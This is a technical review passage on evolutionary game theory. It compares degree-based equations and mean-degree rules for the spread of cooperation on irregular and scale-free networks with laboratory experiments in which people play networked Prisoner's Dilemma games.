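Players on an irregular network have different degrees, so the population equation has no single value of k. A modeller can write a separate equation for the players of each degree, or replace k with some average. Both methods are for players who copy their neighbours. The per-player equations need neither method, because each equation already includes that player's degree.

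### One equation for each degree

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, sort players into classes by degree. Let P(k) be the share of players with degree k, c_k the share of those players who cooperate, and k̄ the mean degree. The derivation has four steps:

1. A player with j neighbours sits at the end of j links. If the degrees of linked players are unrelated, a random neighbour therefore has degree j with probability jP(j)/k̄.
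2. A random neighbour cooperates with probability ℓ = Σ_j jP(j)c_j / k̄.
3. The game has R = 1, T > 1 and S = P = 0, with summed payoffs. A cooperator of degree k earns kℓ and a defector of degree k earns Tkℓ.
4. Each player looks at one random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by T times the larger of their two degrees.

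Writing [y]₊ for y when y is positive and for 0 otherwise, the equation for each class is

**c_k' = ℓ Σ_j (jP(j)/k̄) × {(1 − c_k)c_j[j − Tk]₊ − c_k(1 − c_j)[Tj − k]₊} / (T max(j, k)).**

The first term in the braces counts defectors who switch to cooperation, and the second counts cooperators who switch to defection. A defector copies a cooperating neighbour only if that neighbour has more than T times as many links as the defector. A cooperator copies any defecting neighbour with more than 1/T times as many links as the cooperator. The factor ℓ is the same in every class, so it changes how fast the whole system evolves but not the path it follows.

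### A network with two degrees

Suppose three quarters of the players have two neighbours and one quarter, the hubs, have ten. The mean degree is 4, and a random neighbour is a hub with probability 5/8. Let h be the share of hubs who cooperate and s the share of the other players who do. With T = 1.5, the copying probabilities are:

| Player | Neighbour | Probability of copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
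| Cooperating hub | Defecting hub | ℓ/3 |
| Cooperating hub | Defector with two links | 0 |
| Defecting hub | Any cooperator | 0 |
| Cooperator with two links | Defecting hub | 13ℓ/15 |
| Cooperator with two links | Defector with two links | ℓ/3 |
| Defector with two links | Cooperating hub | 7ℓ/15 |
| Defector with two links | Cooperator with two links | 0 |

Weighting each row by the chance of meeting such a neighbour gives two equations:

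- h' = −(5/24)ℓh(1 − h)
- s' = (ℓ/24)[7h(1 − s) − 3s(1 − s) − 13s(1 − h)]

If all hubs cooperate at the start and nobody else does, h stays at 1 and s rises. After about 26 rounds, 99% of the players with two links cooperate too. If half of each class cooperates at the start, h falls towards zero, because no defecting hub ever sees a cooperator who earns more. After about 570 rounds, only 1% of hubs cooperate. Everyone ends up defecting even if 99% of hubs cooperate at the start.

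The same thing happens with any number of classes. A defector in the class with the highest degree can never find a cooperator with T times as many links, so this class can only lose cooperators. It loses all of them unless all its players cooperate at the start. The next class down then has no cooperating hubs to copy, so it loses its cooperators too, and so on down to the lowest degree. The equations therefore predict that a random starting mix ends in full defection for every T above 1.

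### Why the equations fail for random starts

Poncela and colleagues compared this with simulations on scale-free networks of 4,000 players with a mean degree of 4. They rewired the links at random while keeping every player's degree, as step 1 requires. Half of the players cooperated at the start, and they ran 1,000 simulations for each value of T. Cooperators survived at values of T well above 1. For T between about 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept switching between the two strategies, and very few cooperated all the time.

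The equations miss this because they give cooperating and defecting hubs the same share of cooperating neighbours. In a simulation, neighbours tend to copy a hub, so a defecting hub has fewer cooperators left to exploit, while a cooperating hub gains cooperating neighbours, who raise its payoff. Suppose 8 of a cooperating hub's 10 neighbours cooperate, but only 2 of a defecting hub's 10. With T = 1.5, the cooperator earns 8 and the defector earns 3, so the defector may copy the cooperator. If both had 5 cooperating neighbours, as in the equations at ℓ = 0.5, the cooperator would earn 5 and the defector 7.5, so the cooperator might copy the defector instead.

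When cooperators start on the hubs, all players in a class initially have the same strategy, so the class average describes each of them correctly. Poncela and colleagues tested this by making everyone above a chosen degree (3 or 4) a cooperator. Cooperation then broke down at roughly the same T in the equations and the simulations, although some of it persisted at higher T in the simulations. The equations therefore give a quick but rough estimate of how many of the best-connected players must start as cooperators for cooperation to survive.

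### Replacing the degree by an average

Often one only wants to know the critical ratio b/c for the donation game. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived b/c > k for regular networks with death-birth updating and proposed that the mean degree k̄ could take the place of k on irregular ones. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, argues for the mean degree of neighbours instead:

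**k_nn = (mean of k²) / k̄ = k̄ + (variance of k) / k̄.**

The intuitive argument for b/c > k explains why the threshold becomes k_nn. When a player dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place, and they have more links than average because well-connected players are neighbours of many others. A competing cooperator still gains b from one extra cooperating neighbour, but it pays c for each of its own neighbours, and it has k_nn of them on average. In the two-degree network above, k̄ is 4 and k_nn is 7, so cooperation would need b/c > 7.

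By this rule, unequal degrees always make cooperation harder. In a network whose links are placed at random, k_nn is only k̄ + 1. In a typical scale-free network, k_nn grows without limit as the network grows, and Konno concludes that an infinitely large network of this kind can never favour cooperation. Konno's simulations with 600 or 700 players fit the rule well, but the simulated scale-free networks had a degree exponent of 7.5, so large hubs were far rarer than they are with the usual exponents of 2 to 3.

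Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, study the same game and copying rule, and their result again depends on the mean degree. They track the share of link ends that belong to cooperators rather than the share of players who cooperate, so a cooperator with ten neighbours counts ten times. They also find that under neutral drift, a single cooperator's chance of taking over is proportional to its degree. In the two-degree network, that chance is 2.5/N for a hub and 0.5/N for any other player.

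If a cooperator pays a fixed total cost c and divides a fixed benefit b among its neighbours, the threshold becomes the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is 2.5 in the two-degree network. Someone applying an average-degree rule therefore needs to know whether a cooperator's total cost rises with its number of neighbours.

Earlier simulations on scale-free networks found less success for cooperators than the mean-degree rule predicts. Li and colleagues attribute this to too few runs, because in their formula unequal degrees weaken the effect of selection on a cooperator's chances and make it harder to detect. Their own simulations, with ten times as many runs, came closer to the rule. Konno instead attributes the shortfall to a higher threshold. On random networks the two rules' thresholds differ by only one, so tests there can barely distinguish them.

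### Two joined stars

An exact calculation on a small network shows how far off any average can be. When two linked hubs have two leaves each, the six players have a mean degree of 1.67, and k_nn is 2.2. Solving for the meeting times of random walks, as on the ring of six, gives t_1 = 3.3407, t_2 = 2.3407 and t_3 = 4.0453, so the critical ratio with averaged payoffs is 3.32. Summing payoffs instead multiplies each player's payoff by its degree, and the same meeting times then give a critical ratio of 3.07.

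The comparison becomes more striking as each hub gets more leaves:

| Leaves per hub | k̄ | k_nn | Exact ratio, averaged payoffs | Exact ratio, summed payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 3.32 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 6.24 | 2.67 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 51.2 | 2.52 | 1.07 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | 2.5 | 1 |

The limit of 2.5 for averaged payoffs is a result of Allen and colleagues. With summed payoffs the threshold falls to 1, so any cooperation that produces a net benefit succeeds. The reason is that when one hub dies, the other competes with the dead hub's leaves for its place. A cooperating hub that has converted its own n leaves earns about n(b − c), far more than any leaf can, and this is positive whenever b exceeds c. (For weak selection to apply, δ times this payoff must still be small.)

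Joined stars are a hard test for Konno's rule because it assumes that the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, and nearly every neighbour of a hub in these networks is a leaf. But real networks may also break that assumption. The mean degree also fails for joined stars, as it is too low when payoffs are averaged and, for large stars, too high when they are summed.

Allen and colleagues calculated the exact critical benefit-to-cost ratio, with averaged payoffs, for 1.3 million computer-generated networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71% of them, selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. The critical ratio in these networks was always above the mean degree, although part of that gap comes from their small size, which raises the ratio on regular networks too. The mean degree of neighbours was a reasonable approximation for many networks, but the exact ratio varied considerably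 among networks with the same mean degree of neighbours.

No average of the degrees can remove this variation entirely, because the critical ratio also depends on how the links are arranged. Among the 112 connected networks of six players, Allen and colleagues found some with identical lists of degrees but different critical ratios. A single star never supports cooperation under death-birth updating, but joining two large stars through their hubs gives a critical ratio of 2.5, and joining them through a leaf of each gives 3.

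A more informative quantity is the probability p_v that a neighbour chosen at random by player v would choose v in return. On a regular network it is 1/k for everyone. For networks that meet a certain locality condition, Allen and colleagues show that the critical ratio is 1 divided by a weighted average of the p_v. This also works when links differ in strength. Suppose everyone in a large network has five neighbours, one linked with weight w and the others with weight 1. The critical ratio is then

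(w + 4)² / (w² + 4),

which is 5 for equal weights, 3.2 for w = 4 and 1.9 for w = 10. The number of neighbours has not changed, but each player now deals mostly with one of them. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call the corresponding number an "effective degree", for networks in which the weights of each player's links add up to the same total.

### Communities that are each regular

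Cassese keeps a single equation for x by assuming that the network consists of communities. Everyone in a community has the same degree, and few links run between communities. If P_i is the share of players in communities with degree k_i, the equation is

**x' = x(1 − x)[σ_C x − σ_D(1 − x) + Σ_i P_i B(k_i)],**

where B(k) is the constant that the network adds to the advantage of cooperating on a regular network of degree k. For the donation game under death-birth updating, the bracket is the average of the communities' values of G.

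Suppose half of the players have degree 3 and half have degree 10, with b = 5 and c = 1. The two values of G are 1.50 and −0.57. Their average is 0.47, so cooperation spreads even though b/c is below the mean degree of 6.5. Cassese states in general that b/c above the mean degree is enough for cooperation. The published proof relies on a false inequality, but the result does follow from the equation. G is b − kc multiplied by k/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], which shrinks as k grows. Communities with lower degrees therefore get more weight in the average, and the threshold for b/c cannot exceed the mean degree.

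The equation itself is less secure. On a regular network, G is multiplied by a speed that depends on k, which is harmless when everyone has the same degree. Cassese averages the speeds and the values of G separately. But with summed payoffs the speed, in units of δ, is 0.67 for degree 3 and 7.8 for degree 10. Multiplying before averaging gives

½(0.67 × 1.50) + ½(7.8 × −0.57) ≈ −1.7,

so cooperation declines if both communities start with the same share of cooperators. The threshold becomes 7.5, above the mean degree instead of below it.

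Two communities with few links between them would not keep the same share of cooperators, x, for long. Cooperators would spread in one and decline in the other, so a single x would describe neither. A safer approach is to give each community its own equation and add terms for copying across the links between them.

### Do hubs promote cooperation?

Under Konno's rule, unequal degrees hurt cooperation, yet many papers report that hubs help it. The best known is a 2005 paper by Santos and Pacheco. In *A network criterion for the success of cooperation*, Devlin and Treloar (2009) summarise the evidence as showing that cooperation can be the dominant strategy on certain scale-free networks over the full range of temptations (T from 1 to 2, with R = 1 and S = P = 0). Santos and Pacheco started with half the players cooperating, summed each player's payoffs, and had players copy a better-earning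 neighbour with probability proportional to the payoff gap.

Hubs help cooperation because their neighbours copy them, which raises a hub's payoff if it cooperates and lowers it if it defects. The degree-class equations leave out this effect. Some of the advantage for cooperation in Santos and Pacheco's networks also came from links between hubs. When Poncela and colleagues removed these links by rewiring, cooperators split into several clusters, which defectors could invade more easily. Cooperation fell but still survived at higher T than on random networks without hubs.

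Devlin and Treloar turn this mechanism into a formula. They consider the edge of a cluster of cooperators, where a defector of average degree k̄ meets a cooperator of degree k_nn, and ask when the two do equally well. If both have about the same number of defecting neighbours, cooperators should make up more than half of the population when

**T − 1 < (k_nn − k̄) / k_nn.**

For the two-degree network the right-hand side is 3/7, so cooperation should dominate up to T = 1.43. For a regular network the right-hand side is zero. Devlin and Treloar tested the formula on networks of 10,000 players with mean degrees of 4, 6 and 8 and seven levels of inequality between degrees. It accurately predicted where mostly cooperation changes to mostly defection, especially at mean degrees 6 and 8. The derivation only partly justifies this accuracy, because it compares k̄b with k_nn(b − c), as in a donation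 game. In the simulated game the two players would earn about k̄T and k_nn, which would put the limit for the two-degree network at 1.75.

A high k_nn therefore hinders cooperation under Konno's rule but helps it under Devlin and Treloar's. Both sum payoffs, so the difference must come from the other assumptions. Konno uses death-birth updating, weak selection and a donation game, in which cooperating with a defector costs c. Devlin and Treloar let payoffs strongly affect copying, compare a player with one neighbour, and set S = P = 0, so that a cooperator loses nothing to a defector. The 2006 paper *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* already separates the two lines of work this way, describing Santos and Pacheco's result as one about strong selection.

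### Why averaging removes the advantage

Maciejewski and colleagues show that hubs' ability to help cooperation also depends on summing payoffs rather than averaging them. On a star with a very large number of leaves, under pairwise comparison and weak selection, cooperation succeeds if b/c > 3 when payoffs are summed, but no benefit is large enough for it to succeed when they are averaged.

Take a star with 100 leaves, half of which cooperate, with b = 5 and c = 1. The contests that matter are between the hub and a leaf with the opposite strategy:

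| Contest | Cooperator's payoff, summed | Defector's payoff, summed | Cooperator's payoff, averaged | Defector's payoff, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating hub, defecting leaf | 150 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Defecting hub, cooperating leaf | −1 | 250 | −1 | 2.5 |

When payoffs are summed over neighbours, a cooperating hub earns much more than its defecting leaves once the share of leaves that cooperate is somewhat above c/b, or 20%. Its leaves then copy it, which raises its payoff further. When payoffs are averaged, the hub can earn at most b − c = 4, while a defecting leaf beside it always earns b = 5. Cooperators then lose every contest, whatever their share of the hubs and leaves and however large b is.

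The threshold of 3 also depends on the copying rule. Under death-birth updating, a single star does not support cooperation even with summed payoffs. When a leaf dies, only the hub can replace it. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, and a cooperating leaf always earns c less than a defecting one. The joined stars avoid this problem because each hub can compete to replace the other.

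Maciejewski and colleagues found the same contrast on larger networks, in simulations with 2,500 players and a mean degree of 4. With summed payoffs, a scale-free network raised cooperation compared with a lattice in every type of game except harmony, where everyone cooperates anyway. With averaged payoffs, the scale-free network supported cooperation much less, and in some games it produced less cooperation than the lattice.

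Another model drops the assumption that a hub plays all its neighbours before anyone changes strategy. At each step, either two neighbours play one game or one player reconsiders its strategy, and players accumulate payoffs until they copy someone. Scale-free networks support more cooperation than lattices when games are rare relative to reconsiderations, but almost the same amount when games are frequent. A lattice player that happens to have played many games has a high payoff and rarely copies anyone, so it keeps accumulating payoffs and comes to act much like a hub.

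### Raising the mean degree

On regular networks with death-birth updating, more neighbours always make cooperation harder. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) reports that on scale-free networks, whether more neighbours help or hinder cooperation can depend on how payoffs are combined. The simulations had 5,000 players, who all defected at first. Cooperators appeared only through random changes of strategy, at a rate of 0.005 per step. Ichinose and Sayama used R = 1 and S = P = 0, and varied T from 1.1 to 2 and the mean degree from 4 to 16.

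Cooperation fell as the mean degree rose when payoffs were summed. When payoffs were averaged, cooperation started much lower but rose with the mean degree, so the gap between the two narrowed. Ichinose and Sayama explain the fall by arguing that a new cooperator with fewer neighbours faces fewer defectors. They explain the rise by arguing that a rare cluster with more neighbours is more likely to reach other cooperators. Both explanations would apply to either kind of payoff, so neither explains why cooperation fell with one and rose with the other.

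The mean degree made less difference when half of the players cooperated at the start. Switching to a donation game with c = b − 1 had an even larger effect. Cooperation dropped sharply under both kinds of payoff, and the pattern remained only at b = 1.1, where b/c is 11. It was gone at the next value, b = 1.2, even though b/c is still 6 there. This suggests that the support that hubs give cooperation in simulations with S = P = 0 may not carry over to games in which cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff.

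### What can be calculated in 2026

For weak selection, the exact method works for any network small enough to compute. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues give exact conditions for three irregular families: stars, stars whose leaves are linked in pairs, and joined stars. The formulas for the donation game on these networks come from Allen and colleagues, and formulas for public goods games followed in 2026. The review also cites Li, Wang, Li and Zhang's 2025 extension of the replicator equation to irregular networks.

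Most claims about hubs, however, rest on simulations of scale-free networks under strong selection, which the exact method does not cover.

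## Comparing the predictions with experiments on people

In a typical experiment, a computer places volunteers at the nodes of a network, and in each round they choose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. They earn real money, and after each round they usually see what each neighbour chose and earned. Most studies also run a version in which the computer shuffles everyone's position before every round. This keeps each player's number of neighbours and the payoffs the same, but prevents cooperators from forming lasting clusters.

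The two families of equations predict different effects of shuffling. In the population equation, shuffling removes the advantage B that the network gives cooperators, so shuffled players should behave like a mixed population. In the per-player equations for the donation game, the neighbours' choices don't affect how a player's strategy changes, so cooperation should decline equally fast with or without shuffling.

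### A direct test of b/c > k

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested the rule by varying both sides of it. They arranged players on a ring, each linked to their nearest neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour, and everyone saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

The first experiment had 109 students in 13 sessions of about eight players. Each player had two neighbours, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. Cooperation showed no significant trend when players' positions were fixed, but it fell when they were shuffled. In the second half of the game, the odds of cooperating were 57% lower with shuffling than on the fixed network (p = 0.039).

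The second experiment had 1,163 online participants in 48 sessions of about 24 players each. Players had 2, 4 or 6 neighbours, and b/c was 2, 4 or 6, which gives nine combinations. The game lasted 15 rounds, but players did not know this. Only three combinations satisfy b/c > k: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. In those three, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. By the last round, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high in the three combinations that satisfy the condition as in the other six.

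Part of that difference comes from the higher benefit itself. With b/c held constant, the odds were still about 1.6 times as high, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.047). Shuffling the three successful combinations lowered the odds in the last round by 37%.

The experiment supports a threshold that rises with degree but does not locate it precisely. The rule b/c > k + 1 would divide the nine combinations in the same way. The threshold for imitation updating, k + 2, fits less well because two of the three successful combinations lie exactly on it.

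### Experiments in which the network made no difference

Earlier experiments had found no benefit from a fixed network. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play for 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each group formed a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 0.30, S = 0, T = 0.40 and P = 0.10 euros, equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3 and 0.10 added to every payoff. Players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Cooperation began at 70.0% in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the ten shuffled groups. It then declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

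Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, ran an experiment closer to Nowak and May's simulations. They placed 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each and showed them their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation started above 50% in the first part and at 32% in the third. In both parts it fell to about 20%, roughly the level in the shuffled part.

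Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 players. They put 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network with degrees from 2 to 16. Players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs per link. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. It was similarly low from the start of the 59 shuffled rounds that followed. On the irregular network, cooperation showed no significant trend with degree, although there were too few hubs to measure their behaviour accurately.

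In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested this report's running example, the donation game, in the laboratory, with 1 added to every payoff. The 144 participants played 50 rounds in nine groups, each on a 4 × 4 lattice. Participants in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and those in the other four saw only the choices. In both conditions, cooperation started at 50% and dropped to around 30% after about ten rounds.

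Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found a similar result in a game played in groups. They compared five network shapes with 24 players each, from separate cliques to a random regular network, and found no significant effect of shape on average contributions.

### Did the payoffs meet the threshold?

Rand and colleagues argue that most of the earlier experiments used payoffs for which the theory predicts no benefit. For games other than the donation game, they replace b/c by

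Q* = (R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in a donation game. The condition Q* > k means that x rises at x = 1/2 in the population equation for death-birth updating. With payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0, Q* is 17/3, or 5.67.

These networks are small, so the exact threshold for a regular network of N players, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), is a better standard than k.

| Experiment | Players per network | Degree | b/c or Q* | Exact threshold | Cooperation on the fixed network |
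| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rand and colleagues, students | About 8 | 2 | 6 | About 3 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Fell |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |
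| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to about 30% |

The experiments with 16 and 169 players therefore do not conflict with the theory. With 16 players, the exact threshold for b/c is 7, so the theory does not predict that cooperation will succeed at the value of 5 that Grujić and Lenaerts used. They chose 5 because it exceeds k = 4, expected 45% to 60% cooperation, and concluded that the criterion b/c > k may need revision.

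The large lattice does conflict with the rule. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that their participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. A single run is weak evidence about the exact level of cooperation. Still, 625 people had the degree and payoffs that the rule requires, and cooperation halved. The irregular network is harder to judge. Its degrees ranged from 2 to 16 with a mean of 3.13, but Konno's rule uses the mean degree of neighbours, which could be as high as 7.8.

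Because cooperating with a defector costs nothing in this game, Q* > k is also an incomplete test. The population equation predicts that both strategies coexist under two of the copying rules, even when Q* is below k:

| Degree | Death-birth | Imitation | Pairwise comparison | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 33% | 24% | 0% | About 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 45% | 0% | About 30% |

Players on fixed networks of degree 8 cooperated 20% of the time, which looks close to the prediction for imitation. Shuffled players also cooperated about 20% of the time, although the equation predicts no cooperation for them. Some people evidently cooperate for reasons outside the model, so only the difference between fixed and shuffled networks can show an effect of the network.

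### How people change strategy

In the copying models, a player whose neighbours all use its own strategy cannot change, because it has no other strategy to copy. In the fixed groups studied by Traulsen and colleagues, however, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. The first figure comes from only 45 cases, the second from 1,400. In simulations with the observed amount of random choice, the level of cooperation was almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

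Such exploration breaks up clusters and so raises the threshold. Rand and colleagues calculate the threshold with a formula for weak selection, in which success means that cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run. In their three successful combinations, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 5.1% of the time, and they report thresholds of 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. (At that rate the formula gives 3.21 and 4.84, but the difference does not affect their conclusion.) At the earlier experiment's switching rate of 25% to 28%, the formula gives a threshold of between 10 and 12 for four neighbours on a large network, which is higher than the ratio in any experiment in the table.

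The exploration rate may depend on the game. In the combinations with b/c at or below k, Rand and colleagues found that cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 14.1% of the time. They suggest that people explored so much in the earlier experiment because they correctly judged the game to be unfavourable to cooperation. If so, the threshold for one game cannot use a rate measured in another.

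Traulsen and colleagues found that players who had a neighbour with the other strategy switched more often the further the best-earning such neighbour was ahead of them. They fitted the pairwise-comparison formula and got a selection strength of 1.20. With payoffs in euros, the probability that a player copies a neighbour who earned one euro more would then be 0.77. As they point out, this is far from the weak selection that b/c > k assumes.

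A tendency to copy high earners is hard to distinguish from a tendency to defect. Defectors usually earn the most in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defects appears to be copying the best earner. In the 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues, more than 70% of choices matched the best earner's, but about as many matched when the researchers reassigned the recorded choices to random positions on the lattice. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied this test to the data from the 400 students. About 75% of those choices matched, slightly but significantly more than expected by chance.

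A player's own last choice and the neighbours' last choices together predict the player's next choice better than payoff differences do. People who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours also cooperated. People who have just defected respond little to cooperative neighbours, or become slightly less likely to cooperate. The 2010 study calls this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found it on both of their networks, and payoff differences did not predict what players did next. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* finds support for the pattern in all three of the lattice experiments it examines, but no significant evidence for copying the best earner or for pairwise comparison.

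Hiding the neighbours' payoffs is a cleaner test, because players then cannot copy neighbours based on their payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference in the distribution of cooperation whether payoffs were shown or hidden, but individual choices did differ. In their fitted model, a payoff gap of ten points goes with a 44% chance of switching if players see payoffs and 35% if they don't. So visible payoffs have some influence, but it is modest compared with that of habit. In another of their models, having cooperated in the last round raises the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, and each cooperating neighbour adds about 3.

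### What this means for the population equation

The derivation for death-birth updating uses copying twice. First, copying makes neighbours alike, which determines q and q_D, the probabilities that a cooperator's neighbour and a defector's neighbour cooperate. Exploration undermines this step because a player who switches strategy spontaneously need not match any neighbour. Second, a strategy with higher payoffs is more likely to be copied into an empty place. If people ignore payoffs, this step fails and the term containing b and c drops out of the equation.

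Rand and colleagues measured the difference q − q_D, which they call assortment. It averaged 0.14 over all 15 rounds in the three successful combinations and roughly zero in the other six. Without exploration, the derivation gives an assortment of 1/3 for four neighbours.

Cooperators therefore did cluster, but only weakly. A cooperator competing for an empty place gains (k − 1)(q − q_D)b from its better neighbourhood and loses kc. With four neighbours and b/c = 6, the gain exceeds the loss only if assortment is above 0.22. With two neighbours, the threshold is 0.33 for b/c = 6 and 0.50 for b/c = 4. The average assortment includes the first rounds, before clusters had formed, but the gap between it and these thresholds suggests that payoff-based copying was not the only thing keeping cooperation stable.

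Rand and colleagues offer another explanation for the same condition. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. People who keep cooperating as long as their payoff isn't negative would therefore need only one cooperative neighbour. The rule could then predict behaviour correctly even though people do not follow the process from which Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it.

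Conditional cooperation can also make the network irrelevant. Suppose each player cooperates with probability a + s × (share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round). On a regular network, every player is a neighbour of exactly k others, so the average of these shares is x, and the next round's expected share of cooperators is

a + sx.

Neither the degree nor the arrangement of the links appears. With moody players, a and s depend on the player's own last choice, so clustering can matter again through q. Even so, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reports that a model with the observed proportions of cooperators, defectors and moody players reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks as it does in a mixed population. The large experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues was partly a test of this prediction, and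 its two networks gave nearly identical results.

### What this means for the per-player equations

The per-player equations do not assume that neighbours copy each other, so evidence against copying does not count against them. Their weak point is the assumption that each player follows the slope of its own payoff. In a donation game, that slope does not depend on the neighbours' choices, but people who have just cooperated respond to those choices in donation games also. The equations also cannot explain why shuffling reduced cooperation in the experiments by Rand and colleagues, since shuffling changed neither the players' degrees nor their payoffs.

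Adding Madeo and Mocenni's self-regulation term does not solve this problem, and b still has no effect in the model. Rand and colleagues, however, found that each increase of 1 in b/c raised the odds of cooperating in the last round by about 14%, on top of the effect of crossing the threshold. The alternative version, in which players imagine meeting a copy of themselves, does better. If its strength β is 1 for everyone, it predicts that cooperation grows when b/c > k + 1, which correctly separates the nine combinations. But it too predicts the same result with and without shuffling.

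*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) proposes a different model, in which players balance selfishness with conforming to what others do, and fits it to the data from the two large networks. In this model, neighbours' behaviour influences a player directly, which the self-regulation term does not allow.

In 2021, Madeo and colleagues compared a self-regulated version of the per-player equations with survey data rather than experimental data. They simulated 22 regions of Denmark, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Italy, and divided each population into five cultural groups. A survey scale of civic involvement determined each group's β, and other scales determined how strongly its members favoured their own group. Average cooperation in the simulations correlated at 0.93 with trust in other people and at 0.85 with trust in institutions. When all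 groups had the same β and favoured their own members equally, the correlation was −0.22.

Measuring civic involvement separately from trust improves on choosing β to fit the outcome, although the modellers still chose the formula that converts one into the other. The correlations are weaker evidence than 22 points would suggest, because the regions cluster by country, with Denmark and the Netherlands at the top and Italy at the bottom, and so are far from independent. Trust is also only a proxy for cooperation. The comparison did not test the model's main prediction about degree, that people with more partners should cooperate less, because every simulated network had the same average degree of 4.
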